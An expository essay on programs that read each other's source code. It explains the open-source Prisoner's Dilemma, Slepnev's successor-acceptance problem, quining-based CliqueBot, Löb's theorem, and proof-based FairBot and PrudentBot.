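# Self-trust by proof and by quining in agents that read source code

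## Programs that read each other's code, and the problem of choosing a successor

In game theory, an open-source game is a game between computer programs in which each program receives the other's source code before choosing a move. In a closely related problem, a single program that may hand over its work receives the code of a candidate successor and has to accept or refuse the candidate. In both settings, the hardest case is often a copy of the reader or a slightly altered version of it, although this case looks the easiest. A program can compare the other program's text with its own, a technique called quining, or it can search for a mathematical proof that the other program will behave well. Proof search is more flexible, but it runs into limits that Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb found in formal theories of arithmetic. Here, a program "accepts" or "trusts" another if it answers yes after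 reading the other's code, and the words carry no psychological meaning.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

Most work on open-source games starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with Player 1's payoff first in each pair:

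| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: C | (2,2) | (0,3) |
| Player 1: D | (3,0) | (1,1) |

Whatever the other player does, a player gets one unit more by defecting (3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector). Defecting also leaves the other player with two units less. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1, although both could have had 2. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Here we assume that the table lists everything the players care about, so there is no later round in which to retaliate and no reputation to protect.

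Each player now submits a program, and the programs read each other's code before they move. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) recounts that Ken Binmore considered games between such programs in the 1980s, and that J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself (CliqueBot). In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

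The case for defection weakens in this version of the game. In the ordinary game, a player's choice does not affect the opponent's move, so the player can compare the two rows of the table one column at a time. When programs read each other's code, the opponent's move depends on the code the player submits, so replacing a cooperating program with a defecting one may change the column as well as the row.

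A program can predict its opponent's move by running the opponent's code, but if the opponent does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. A program called FairBot avoids this regress by searching for a proof that its opponent cooperates.

### The successor problem

Vladimir Slepnev's 2017 post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* carries these ideas over to succession. "Tiling" is the property of an agent design that approves successors of the same design, without end. Slepnev's toy model has a program X that receives one of two questions:

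1. Would you like some chocolate?
2. Given the source code of a program Y, do you accept Y as your successor?

X is a winner if X says yes to chocolate, every program Y that X accepts does too, every program Z that such a Y accepts does too, and so on. Otherwise X is a loser. Equivalently, X is a winner if every finite chain of programs that starts with X, and in which each program accepts the next, ends in a program that says yes to chocolate.

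Suppose A accepts B, B accepts C, and C refuses chocolate. All three are losers, even if A and B both like chocolate. Slepnev counts C as losing in one step, B in two and A in three. These steps are links in the chain, not computing time, as Slepnev clarified for a reader of the post. An endless chain doesn't by itself make a program lose. A program that likes chocolate and accepts only its own copies has an endless chain, but it wins because the chain never reaches a refusal.

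The model also gives every program access to an oracle, a device that correctly determines whether Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers, proves a given sentence. No ordinary computer program could do this. A search through all possible proofs will find a proof if one exists, but otherwise it never stops. The oracle lets Slepnev set aside the question of what a program should do while it is still uncertain about a mathematical statement.

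Slepnev begins with three programs, all of which say yes to chocolate:

- Program 1 accepts nobody.
- Program 2 accepts Y if and only if Y has the same source code as Program 2.
- Program 3 accepts Y if and only if PA proves that Y is a winner.

All three programs win. Program 1 has no successors that could lose, and Program 2 has only copies of itself. Program 3 accepts only programs that PA proves are winners, and these do win as long as PA proves nothing false. Slepnev objects that the three programs reject too many candidates. Program 1 rejects every candidate, and Program 2 rejects a copy with one irrelevant change in its code. Program 3 rejects even its own exact copy, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Slepnev wants a winner that accepts itself, harmless variants of itself, and as many other winners as possible.

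In the open-source Prisoner's Dilemma, Program 1 corresponds to defection, Program 2 to cooperation by quining, and Program 3 to simulating the opponent. FairBot's method has no counterpart among the three programs, and Slepnev took that gap as a hint about where to look for a better one. A companion post, *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, explains the analogy. An agent that cooperates and an agent that picks a successor both need another agent to act in ways that serve their goals, and neither can fully understand an agent as complex as itself. Slepnev concludes that any good theory of cooperation between AIs would also be a theory of stable self-modification, so neither problem can be much easier than the other.

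The analogy doesn't support a conclusion that strong. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each program's move may depend on how the other treats it, but acceptance goes only one way, since X judges Y and Y's answer about chocolate need not depend on X. Two programs that defect also each get one unit less than if both had cooperated, whereas Program 1 is a full winner because the definition doesn't penalize refusing a good successor. The reason for wanting a more general program comes from outside the toy problem.

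On a more practical level, commenters on the companion post pointed out that an opponent may hand over false source code, while a program can build its own successor in a test environment and inspect it there. The open-source Prisoner's Dilemma assumes the code is genuine, so this objection applies to the model's use and not to its logic. Slepnev's original post lists the right analogy between self-modification and game theory as an open question.

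### What Peano arithmetic proves about its own proofs

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference that a machine can apply and check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes PA as a few axioms about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction: if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. Induction supplies infinitely many axioms, one for each property the language can express, but a machine can still recognise each of them.

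PA's formulas are about numbers, so we have to encode programs and proofs as numbers before we can reason about them in PA. Gödel assigned a number to every formula and every sequence of formulas so that a machine can convert between text and number. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation, and a formula of arithmetic can express the relation "number p codes a proof of the sentence with number x". The notation □P abbreviates the sentence "there is a number that codes a proof of P in PA".

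"PA proves P" and □P are easy to confuse. The first is a remark about PA, made from outside, to the effect that a certain finite text exists. The second is itself a sentence of arithmetic, which PA may prove, refute or leave undecided. □P is true exactly when PA proves P, but whether PA proves □P is a further question. Three rules govern the box:

- Checking: if PA proves P, then PA proves □P.
- Chaining: PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
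- Internal checking: PA proves □P → □□P.

The checking rule holds because a proof is a finite text, checking it is a finite calculation, and PA can reproduce any finite calculation. Chaining holds because a proof of P → Q, followed by a proof of P and then the line Q, is a proof of Q. Internal checking is the checking rule formalised within PA. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* accepts it without proof because the details run to about a dozen pages.

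A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. The argument that Program 3 wins depends on assuming that PA is sound, as does nearly every guarantee in this field. Consistency is a weaker condition, which requires only that PA does not prove a contradiction. If ⊥ stands for a plainly false sentence such as 0 = 1, then the sentence ¬□⊥, usually abbreviated Con, expresses that PA is consistent.

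Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that PA, if consistent, does not prove Con, the sentence stating that PA is consistent. The same holds for every consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic. Adding Con to PA as an axiom gives a stronger theory, PA+1, which does not prove its own consistency either. Such theories also cannot prove themselves sound, because soundness implies consistency. This is no reason to doubt PA, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a proof of Con in PA would not be evidence that PA is consistent.

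The theorem matters for any program that acts on proofs, because it implies that PA cannot prove that an unlimited proof search would fail. If there is a proof of P, then PA also proves □P by the checking rule. If there is no proof of P, then ¬□P is true, but PA cannot prove it, whatever P is. This is because a contradiction implies everything, so PA proves □⊥ → □P, or equivalently ¬□P → Con. A proof of ¬□P would therefore give a proof of Con, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

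Barasz and colleagues give the simple example of DefectBot, a program that always defects. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so, since PA is consistent, it has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 proves that PA has no such proof, but PA itself does not.

The successor problem has the same asymmetry. Program 3 accepts Y exactly when □(Y is a winner) is true. PA proves every acceptance but never proves a rejection, even when Y plainly refuses chocolate and PA proves that Y is a loser.

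The asymmetry depends on the search having no limit on proof length. Critch studies programs that look only at proofs of up to k characters. There are finitely many texts of that length, so PA can prove that a search fails by checking them all, although such a proof is far longer than k characters.

### Self-reference in programs and in sentences

Program 2 has to compare another program's code with its own, so it needs a description of its own code. Quoting the whole program inside itself cannot work, because the quotation would have to contain a further quotation, and so on for ever. The way out is to store a template once and use it twice. A program that prints its own text is called a quine, and here is one in the programming language Python:

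```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap marked by `%r`. The second line fills the gap with a quotation of the template itself and prints the result, which is exactly the two lines of the program. (In the template, `\n` starts a new line and `%%` stands for a single percent sign.) A program can also build its own text this way and then use it for something else, such as comparing it with the text of Y. Kleene's recursion theorem, a basic result of computability theory, guarantees that for any computable procedure that takes a program's source code as input, some program carries out that procedure on its own code.

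The diagonal lemma is the counterpart in arithmetic. Let A(x) be any formula with one free variable, and write ⌜D⌝ for the code number of a sentence D. The lemma states that for every such A(x) there is a sentence D for which PA proves

D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives a proof that follows the quine closely. It uses an operation d that takes the number of a formula with one gap and returns the number of the sentence made by putting that number into the gap. The operation is mechanical, so arithmetic can express it. Let B(x) be the formula "A holds of d(x)", and let k be its number. Putting k into the gap of B(x) gives a sentence D, which is true exactly when A holds of d(k). But d(k) is the number of D, so D is true exactly when A holds of D's own number. The formula B(x) plays the part of the quine's template, and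 k is its quotation.

Logicians call D a fixed point of A. The lemma guarantees only that PA proves that D and A(⌜D⌝) have the same truth value. This is weaker than saying that D refers to itself, though such sentences are commonly described that way.

Applying the lemma to the formula "x has no proof in PA" gives Gödel's sentence G, for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G. If PA proved G, it would prove □G by the checking rule and ¬□G by the equivalence, so it would be inconsistent. The lemma also explains how an acceptance test can refer to the program that runs it. A program may accept Y on the condition that PA proves some statement about both Y and the program itself, and the lemma ensures that a formula with that behaviour exists.

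### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite of Gödel's sentence. Suppose PA proves H ↔ □H, so that H is equivalent to its own provability. Does PA prove H? Both answers look coherent at first, since H would be true if it had a proof and false if it had none. Löb settled the matter in 1955, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, with a theorem that covers far more than Henkin's case:

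If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

Henkin's sentence meets the condition, so PA proves it.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only for sentences P that it also proves. This is surprising because □P → P means only that P is true if PA proves it, which is correct for every P if PA is sound. Critch gives the example of a conjecture that nobody has settled. We might readily grant that the conjecture is true if it is provable, but if PA could prove this conditional, it would also prove the conjecture itself, even if the conjecture were false.

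Löb's proof resembles Curry's paradox, as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out. The paradox seems to prove any claim at all, such as that pigs can fly. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, pigs can fly", and suppose that S is true. Then the conditional holds and its condition is met, so pigs can fly. We have now shown that if S is true, pigs can fly, which is the conditional that S states. So S is true, and therefore pigs can fly. Arithmetic cannot express truth for its own sentences, so Löb used provability instead. Provability does not by itself let us infer P from □P, so the theorem takes that step as its hypothesis.

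Assume, then, that PA proves □P → P. PA also proves each of the following lines, which follow the version in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*:

1. S ↔ (□S → P). The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P".
2. S → (□S → P). This is one half of line 1.
3. □(S → (□S → P)). PA has proved line 2, so by the checking rule it proves that line 2 is provable.
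4. □S → □(□S → P). The chaining rule distributes the box over the first arrow.
5. □S → (□□S → □P). The chaining rule does the same for the second arrow.
6. □S → □□S. This is internal checking.
7. □S → □P. Line 6 supplies the □□S that line 5 asks for.
8. □P → P. This is the hypothesis of the theorem.
9. □S → P. Lines 7 and 8 join up.
10. S. Line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1, so the left-hand side follows.
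11. □S. PA has just proved S, so by the checking rule it proves □S.
12. P. This follows from lines 9 and 11.

The proof uses the hypothesis only at line 8, so the first seven lines hold for any P. Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where P is ⊥. Con is the sentence ¬□⊥, which is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If PA proved Con, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥.

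Löb's theorem requires PA to prove □P → P, and the truth of this sentence is not enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (2008) presents a puzzle that comes from ignoring this difference and writing the theorem as the single formula (□P → P) → P. By elementary logic, this formula implies ¬□P → P, so every sentence without a proof would be true. Since there is no proof that 2 = 1, it would follow that 2 = 1.

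The mistake is to assume □P → P temporarily and then run Löb's proof from it. Lines 9 and 10 still follow under that assumption, but line 11 does not. The checking rule applies only to sentences that PA proves outright, and here S follows from PA together with an extra assumption, so we can't infer □S. PA does prove a version with a box around each part, □(□P → P) → □P.

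## Trust by identical source code

A program can accept a copy of itself without proving anything, by comparing the other program's text with its own. This method grew out of an argument about human players. In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two fully rational players in the same situation must reach the same decision, so each should cooperate, because each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) replaced the players with programs, which avoided the questions about free will that Rapoport's argument raises. Following Ken Binmore's suggestion to study players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads, Howard let each program read its opponent's code.

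Howard's program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Howard imagined a tournament in which five CliqueBots and five programs that always defect play each other once. Each defector gets 1 point from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each CliqueBot gets 2 points from each of its four games against copies and 1 point from each of its five games against defectors, for a total of 13.

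Shortly before his paper was printed, Howard discovered that Preston McAfee had established the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that McAfee specified the program with a formula from recursion theory, while Howard wrote it in BASIC.

### How CliqueBot works

```
CliqueBot(X):
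    if X = the source code of CliqueBot: return C
    otherwise: return D
```

The second line requires CliqueBot to have its own text. Howard's BASIC program contains 18 lines of instructions, 18 data lines that store a copy of those instructions, and a final END line. It goes through the stored copy twice, first to check that the opponent's first 18 lines match the stored instructions, and then to check that the next 18 lines are the same instructions, each with the word DATA in front.

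The quine from the previous section gives a shorter version in Python:

```
t = 't = %r\ndef move(x): return "C" if x == t %% t else "D"'
def move(x): return "C" if x == t % t else "D"
```

As in the quine, the expression `t % t` produces the full text of these two lines. The program then compares that text with `x`, its opponent's code.

CliqueBot cooperates if and only if its opponent's source code is identical to its own, so two copies of it cooperate with each other. This rule also makes CliqueBot unexploitable, which means that no program can defect against it while it cooperates. Any opponent it cooperates with has the same code and therefore cooperates too.

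Two CliqueBots also form an equilibrium. Suppose Player 2 submits CliqueBot. Player 1 gets 2 by submitting CliqueBot as well. If Player 1 submits anything else, Player 2's program defects, and Player 1 gets at most 1.

### Tennenholtz's program equilibrium

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, proved this last result for a small, loop-free programming language in which every program halts. Programs in this language can refer directly to the submitted files, so they don't need to reconstruct their own text. They test for identity with the single condition "IF P1 = P2".

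Tennenholtz then generalised the result to games with any number of players and any finite set of moves. A player's threat point is the most the player can get when all the others try to keep that payoff down. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because the other player can always defect. He proved that program equilibria can produce exactly those payoffs that the players can reach with some combination of strategies, possibly randomised, and that give each player at least their threat point.

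In Tennenholtz's proof, all players submit the same program text, which lists each player's strategy and a punishment to use against each player who deviates. If one player submits a different text, the other programs detect the difference and carry out the punishment, so the deviator gets at most the threat-point payoff.

The theorem also covers unequal outcomes. For example, a shared text might have Player 1 always cooperate and Player 2 cooperate half the time. Player 1 then gets 1 on average and Player 2 gets 2.5, and neither gains by submitting another program. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because if both programs always defect, neither player gains by replacing theirs. Comparing source code therefore makes cooperation stable once the players have settled on it, but does not lead them to settle on it.

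Nakayama's *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an evolutionary argument for CliqueBot over defection. In a population of defectors, a few CliqueBots get 1 against defectors, as everyone else does, and 2 against each other. In a population of CliqueBots, a few defectors get 1 from each game, while the CliqueBots get 2 from most of theirs. The argument compares defection with a single version of CliqueBot, so it doesn't help to choose between versions.

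### Why Program 2 wins

Program 2, which accepts only candidates with its own source code, is CliqueBot's counterpart in Slepnev's successor problem. It wins if every finite chain of accepted successors starting with it ends in a program that answers yes to chocolate.

We prove something slightly stronger by induction on the length of the chain, namely that the last program always has Program 2's text.

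1. A chain of length 1 consists of Program 2 alone, so the claim holds.
2. Suppose the claim holds for chains of length n, and take a chain of length n + 1. Its first n programs form a chain of length n, so the nth program has Program 2's text. A program with that text accepts only programs with the same text. The last program in the chain therefore has Program 2's text too.

Since any program with this text says yes to chocolate, Program 2 is a winner.

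The proof assumes that programs with the same text behave the same way. Any stored data that affects a program's answers must therefore count as part of its text, and Howard adopts this rule for the tournament. Otherwise, the proof uses only the definition of Program 2 and ordinary induction. It does not assume that PA or any other theory is sound.

Program 3, by contrast, accepts whatever PA proves to be a winner. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, and Program 3 would accept every candidate, including those that refuse chocolate. Program 2 would still give the same answers and win. The induction is also simple enough for PA to carry out, so Program 3 accepts Program 2 even though it rejects its own copy.

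### Copies that reject each other

The drawback of this security is that Program 2 rejects nearly every other winner. Let Program 2a be one version of Program 2, and let Program 2b be the same program with an added comment line, which has no effect when the program runs. Program 2b's stored template also includes the comment, so 2b still compares candidates with its own full text. The proof above applies to both programs, so both are winners, yet each accepts itself and rejects the other.

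Howard noticed the same problem in the tournament, where inserting a few extra spaces creates a new type of program that cooperates only with its own type. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that McAfee's and Howard's programs would have defected against each other. In Daniel Filan's podcast episode *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld describes two players with the same plan who word it differently. One writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate", so their programs defect against each other. The players can avoid this by agreeing on a text beforehand, but that is hard for people who write more complicated programs independently and at different times.

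Under Howard's payoffs, if ten identical CliqueBots each play the other nine once, each gets 18 points. If there are two versions with five copies each, each program gets 13. If all ten versions are different, each program gets 9, the same as if they had all been written to defect.

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026) describes CliqueBot as refusing to cooperate with programs that are functionally identical but formatted differently. This isn't quite right for Programs 2a and 2b or for the corresponding CliqueBots. Programs 2a and 2b compute different functions, because they give opposite answers when asked about 2a, and again when asked about 2b.

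If a programmer adds the comment to the code but forgets to add it to the template, the resulting program, 2c, computes exactly the same function as 2a. Both programs compare candidates with the text of 2a, so both accept 2a and reject 2c, which means that 2c rejects itself. In the successor problem, 2c is still a winner, because its only successor, 2a, is a winner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same mistake hurts the altered CliqueBot, because it cooperates with the original, which defects against it. Nakayama proved that every program of CliqueBot's type has a counterpart like this, which computes the same function and which the original exploits.

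### Normalised text and fixed lists

We can make Program 2 less sensitive by having it put both texts into a standard form before comparing them. For example, it might delete comments and surplus spaces and rename the variables in order of appearance. If the program also stores its own text in this standard form, two versions that differ only in a comment accept each other. The induction still works as long as programs with the same standard form always give the same answers. A careless normaliser might break this condition by deleting text that looks like a comment but affects what the program does.

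Nakayama used Kleene's recursion theorem to prove that, for any relation between programs that an algorithm can decide, there is a program that cooperates with exactly those programs that stand in the relation to it. Such cooperation may be one-sided, so Nakayama uses a relation called kinship to make it mutual. In the simplest case, two programs are kin if both can be made by adding redundant instructions to a common ancestor. All kin of a kin-recognising program recognise the same kin and cooperate with each other. However, programs built on different ancestors may belong to different families, which defect against each other.

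Howard suggested comparing only the subroutines that the two programs use to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the rest of their code could differ completely. To apply this test, a program has to identify the subroutine its opponent will actually use, which is easy only if the programmers have agreed on a layout.

Another repair is to give the program a list of other texts to accept. In the successor problem, this is safe if every program on the list is a winner. A chain then consists of copies of the original program until it reaches a program on the list, after which it can't reach a refusal.

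In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the list should include only programs that cooperate with the new program, whose text contains the list. An improved CliqueBot that lists the old CliqueBot would get 0 against it, since the old one defects against any text that differs from its own. Two new programs can list each other, but they can't both quote each other in full, because each text would have to be longer than the other. Instead, the first program can store the second's full text, while the second reconstructs the first's text by quining. Howard observed that the self-recognition method also produces a pair of programs P and Q that recognise each other but not themselves. LaVictoire and colleagues object that the programmers behind any two cooperating programs must still have anticipated each other. Normalisation has the same limitation, since the programmer has to decide in advance which differences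 don't matter.

### Why no program can test for the same behaviour

It would be better for an agent to ignore the source code's text and accept every program that behaves as it does. Such an agent could not be exploited in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose X cooperates with exactly those programs that give the same answers as X on every input. X then cooperates with itself, so any program that behaves like X also cooperates with X.

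No program X can cooperate with exactly those programs that behave like X. For any program M, we can build a program Y that first runs M, ignores the result, and then does whatever X would do with Y's input. If M halts, Y behaves exactly like X. If M runs forever, Y never answers, so it doesn't behave like X. X would therefore cooperate with Y if and only if M halts. This would give us a general method for deciding whether programs halt, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

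This is a special case of Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem is about ordinary programs, but the programs in the successor problem can consult an oracle about provability in PA. The oracle doesn't help, because the candidates can use it too. Turing's argument still shows that no program with the oracle can decide, for every program with the same oracle, whether it halts.

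Whether a program is a winner depends only on its answers, so being a winner is also a property of the program's behaviour. Some programs win and others lose, so no program can accept all winners and reject all losers. Any repaired version of Program 2 that always answers and accepts only winners must therefore reject some winner. We can add that winner to the list, but the same argument applies to the longer list.

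Rice's theorem rules out only tests that give the right answer for every program. A program can still accept a candidate when it finds a proof of good behaviour and refuse otherwise. FairBot does this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it is less brittle than a program that requires identical source code.

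## Cooperation by searching for proofs about each other

FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Programs with completely different texts can pass this test, as long as PA can prove that they cooperate with FairBot. Vladimir Slepnev, who later posed the successor problem, first showed that FairBot cooperates with itself. Barasz and colleagues published the proof with Slepnev's permission and built a theory of similar programs around it.

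```
FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X cooperates with FairBot": return C
    otherwise: return D
```

The sentence in quotation marks mentions FairBot, so the program needs a description of its own code, which it gets by quining. CliqueBot uses such a description to compare texts, while FairBot uses it to state what it is trying to prove. FairBot searches through proofs of any length, so no ordinary computer could run it. Barasz and colleagues therefore define an agent as a formula of arithmetic with one gap. The agent cooperates with Y if the formula is true when Y's code number fills the gap. Like the oracle in the successor problem, this definition ignores limits on computing time.

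### Why two FairBots cooperate

Suppose two programmers write FairBot independently. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let B be the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". By the definition of FairBot, PA proves A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

These equivalences seem to allow two outcomes. Both programs might cooperate because each finds a proof about the other, or both might defect because neither finds one. Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection:

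1. □B → A, and □A → B. These are halves of the two equivalences.
2. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof of "A and B" easily extends to a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. A ∧ B. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 3.

PA thus proves that both programs cooperate, so both searches succeed. The argument relies only on the two equivalences, so the programs may differ in layout, programming language and how they code formulas as numbers. If the programs are identical, A and B are the same sentence, and A ↔ □A is the case Henkin asked about.

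FairBot is also unexploitable if PA is sound. If FairBot cooperates with X, then PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and since PA proves only true sentences, X does cooperate. CliqueBot is unexploitable whether or not PA is sound. If PA were inconsistent, FairBot would cooperate with every program, including DefectBot.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so FairBot does too and gets 2, although it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake and propose PrudentBot, which adds a second test:

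```
PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves "X cooperates with PrudentBot"
       and PA+1 proves "X defects against DefectBot": return C
    otherwise: return D
```

The second test identifies opponents that cooperate with everyone. CooperateBot fails it because it cooperates with DefectBot, and PA+1, which proves nothing false, can't prove otherwise. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot. It also defects against DefectBot, which fails the first test. Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, because it cooperates only if it has a proof that its opponent cooperates with it.

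The second test uses PA+1 (PA plus the statement that PA is consistent) because PA is too weak to show that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects exactly if PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. As shown above, PA+1 proves that no such proof exists, but PA does not. By the same reasoning, PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. If the second test used PA instead, PrudentBot would defect against FairBot and against its own copy.

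With PA+1, both FairBot and PrudentBot pass the second test, and PA can prove that they do, because it can verify the relevant proofs in PA+1. Cooperation with these opponents therefore depends only on the first test, so PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot if and only if □(FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot). The argument for two FairBots then applies, both here and when PrudentBot meets itself. A still stronger theory in the second test would let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it less safe.

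The table gives the payoff of the program in each row against the program in each column:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In every column, PrudentBot does at least as well as the other three. No program can do so against all possible opponents, because for every program X there is an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. TrollBot therefore cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot. The researchers don't expect to encounter such a program in practice, but they have no formal criterion that excludes it.

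To cooperate with FairBot but not with CooperateBot, a program needs a test like PrudentBot's second one, which depends on what the opponent does to a third program. Suppose a program X decides only by what is provable about its opponent's move against X, and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. By the checking rule, PA also proves that FairBot's condition is met, so it proves that FairBot cooperates with X. PA proves the same of CooperateBot. X therefore cannot distinguish the two, and it cooperates with both.

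Barasz and colleagues argue that it is not unfair to exploit a program that always cooperates. They give the example of a person with a cold who would rather stay at home than infect others. The virus could mutate into a form that puts the person in hospital and might start an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays the part of CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks the patient should infect friends in return for the virus not mutating. If the patient cared about the virus's welfare, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

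### FairBots that use different theories

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different theories. Barasz and colleagues give the extreme example of a FairBot that uses PA+1 and another that uses PA+¬Con, which is PA with the axiom that PA is inconsistent. PA+¬Con is consistent, because otherwise PA would prove its own consistency. The two theories contradict each other, but both contain PA, and PA can verify that they do.

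Let □₁ stand for provability in PA+1, □₂ for provability in PA+¬Con, and □ for provability in PA, as before. Then A ↔ □₁B and B ↔ □₂A. If PA proves A ∧ B, then PA+1 proves B and PA+¬Con proves A, so both programs cooperate. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and Löb's theorem gives A ∧ B. The same argument works for any two theories that share a part for which Löb's theorem holds, provided this part can prove that both theories contain it.

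The result concerns cooperation only. The FairBot that uses PA+¬Con can be exploited, because its theory isn't sound. One program that exploits it cooperates if and only if PA proves a contradiction. PA+¬Con proves that this program cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates, but the program defects.

### Why modal agents have only one outcome

FairBot and PrudentBot are what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent cooperates exactly when a fixed logical formula about what is provable is true. The formula may mention the opponent's moves against the agent and against certain simpler modal agents, but only within the scope of □, which means "it is provable that". Let p mean that the opponent cooperates with the agent, and let q mean that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. FairBot's formula is □p, and PrudentBot's is □p ∧ □(Con → ¬q).

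When two modal agents meet, each one's move depends on what is provable about the other's. Substituting one definition into the other gives an equation x ↔ φ(x), where x is the sentence "the first agent cooperates". An equation of this form may have many fixed points (sentences that satisfy it) or none. For example, every sentence satisfies x ↔ x, and no sentence satisfies x ↔ ¬x. Barasz and colleagues point out that an earlier proposal by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge had this problem, because its strategies depended directly on each other's moves.

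The boxes prevent this. If x appears in φ(x) only inside boxes, the equation always has a fixed point, and PA proves that any two fixed points are equivalent. To see why they must be equivalent, suppose that PA proves x ↔ φ(x) and y ↔ φ(y):

1. □(x ↔ y) → (φ(x) ↔ φ(y)). If x and y are provably equivalent, we can replace one with the other inside a box.
2. □(x ↔ y) → (x ↔ y). This follows from line 1 and the two equations.
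3. x ↔ y. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 2.

The outcome of a game between two modal agents therefore depends only on their formulas, and a modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA proves that they make the same move against every agent. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because it cooperates with an exact copy of itself but not with a harmless variant.

We can compute the outcome without searching for proofs, using a method from modal logic called Kripke semantics. Here it amounts to evaluating the formulas at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. At level 0, every boxed sentence counts as true. At each higher level, a boxed sentence counts as true if the sentence in the box was true at all lower levels. After finitely many levels the values stop changing, and the final values are the agents' actual moves. The following table shows the move of the first program in each pair:

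| Level | FairBot against DefectBot | FairBot against FairBot | PrudentBot against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C |
| 1 | D | C | C |
| 2 and above | D | C | D |

At level 0, "DefectBot cooperates" counts as provable, so FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. The sentence is false at level 0, so it no longer counts as provable at level 1, and FairBot defects. The levels also show how strong a theory must be to prove each result. PA proves what is true at every level, and PA+n proves what is true from level n upwards. PA therefore proves that two FairBots cooperate, but only PA+2 and stronger theories prove that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that checks the results.

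### The program that needs a proof to defect

FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares it with CUPOD(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects. DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with the same limit on proof length.

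When k is large, two copies of CUPOD(k) defect against each other, while two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate. CUPOD looks like the more cooperative program because, if its proof system is sound, it never defects against an opponent that cooperates. The argument for two FairBots explains both results. It works equally well with "defects" in place of "cooperates", so each program, when it faces a copy of itself, makes the move for which it requires a proof.

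Over several presentations, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DUPOC does against its own copy. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% incorrectly guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect. The poll was informal, but it shows how easily people with relevant training make this mistake.

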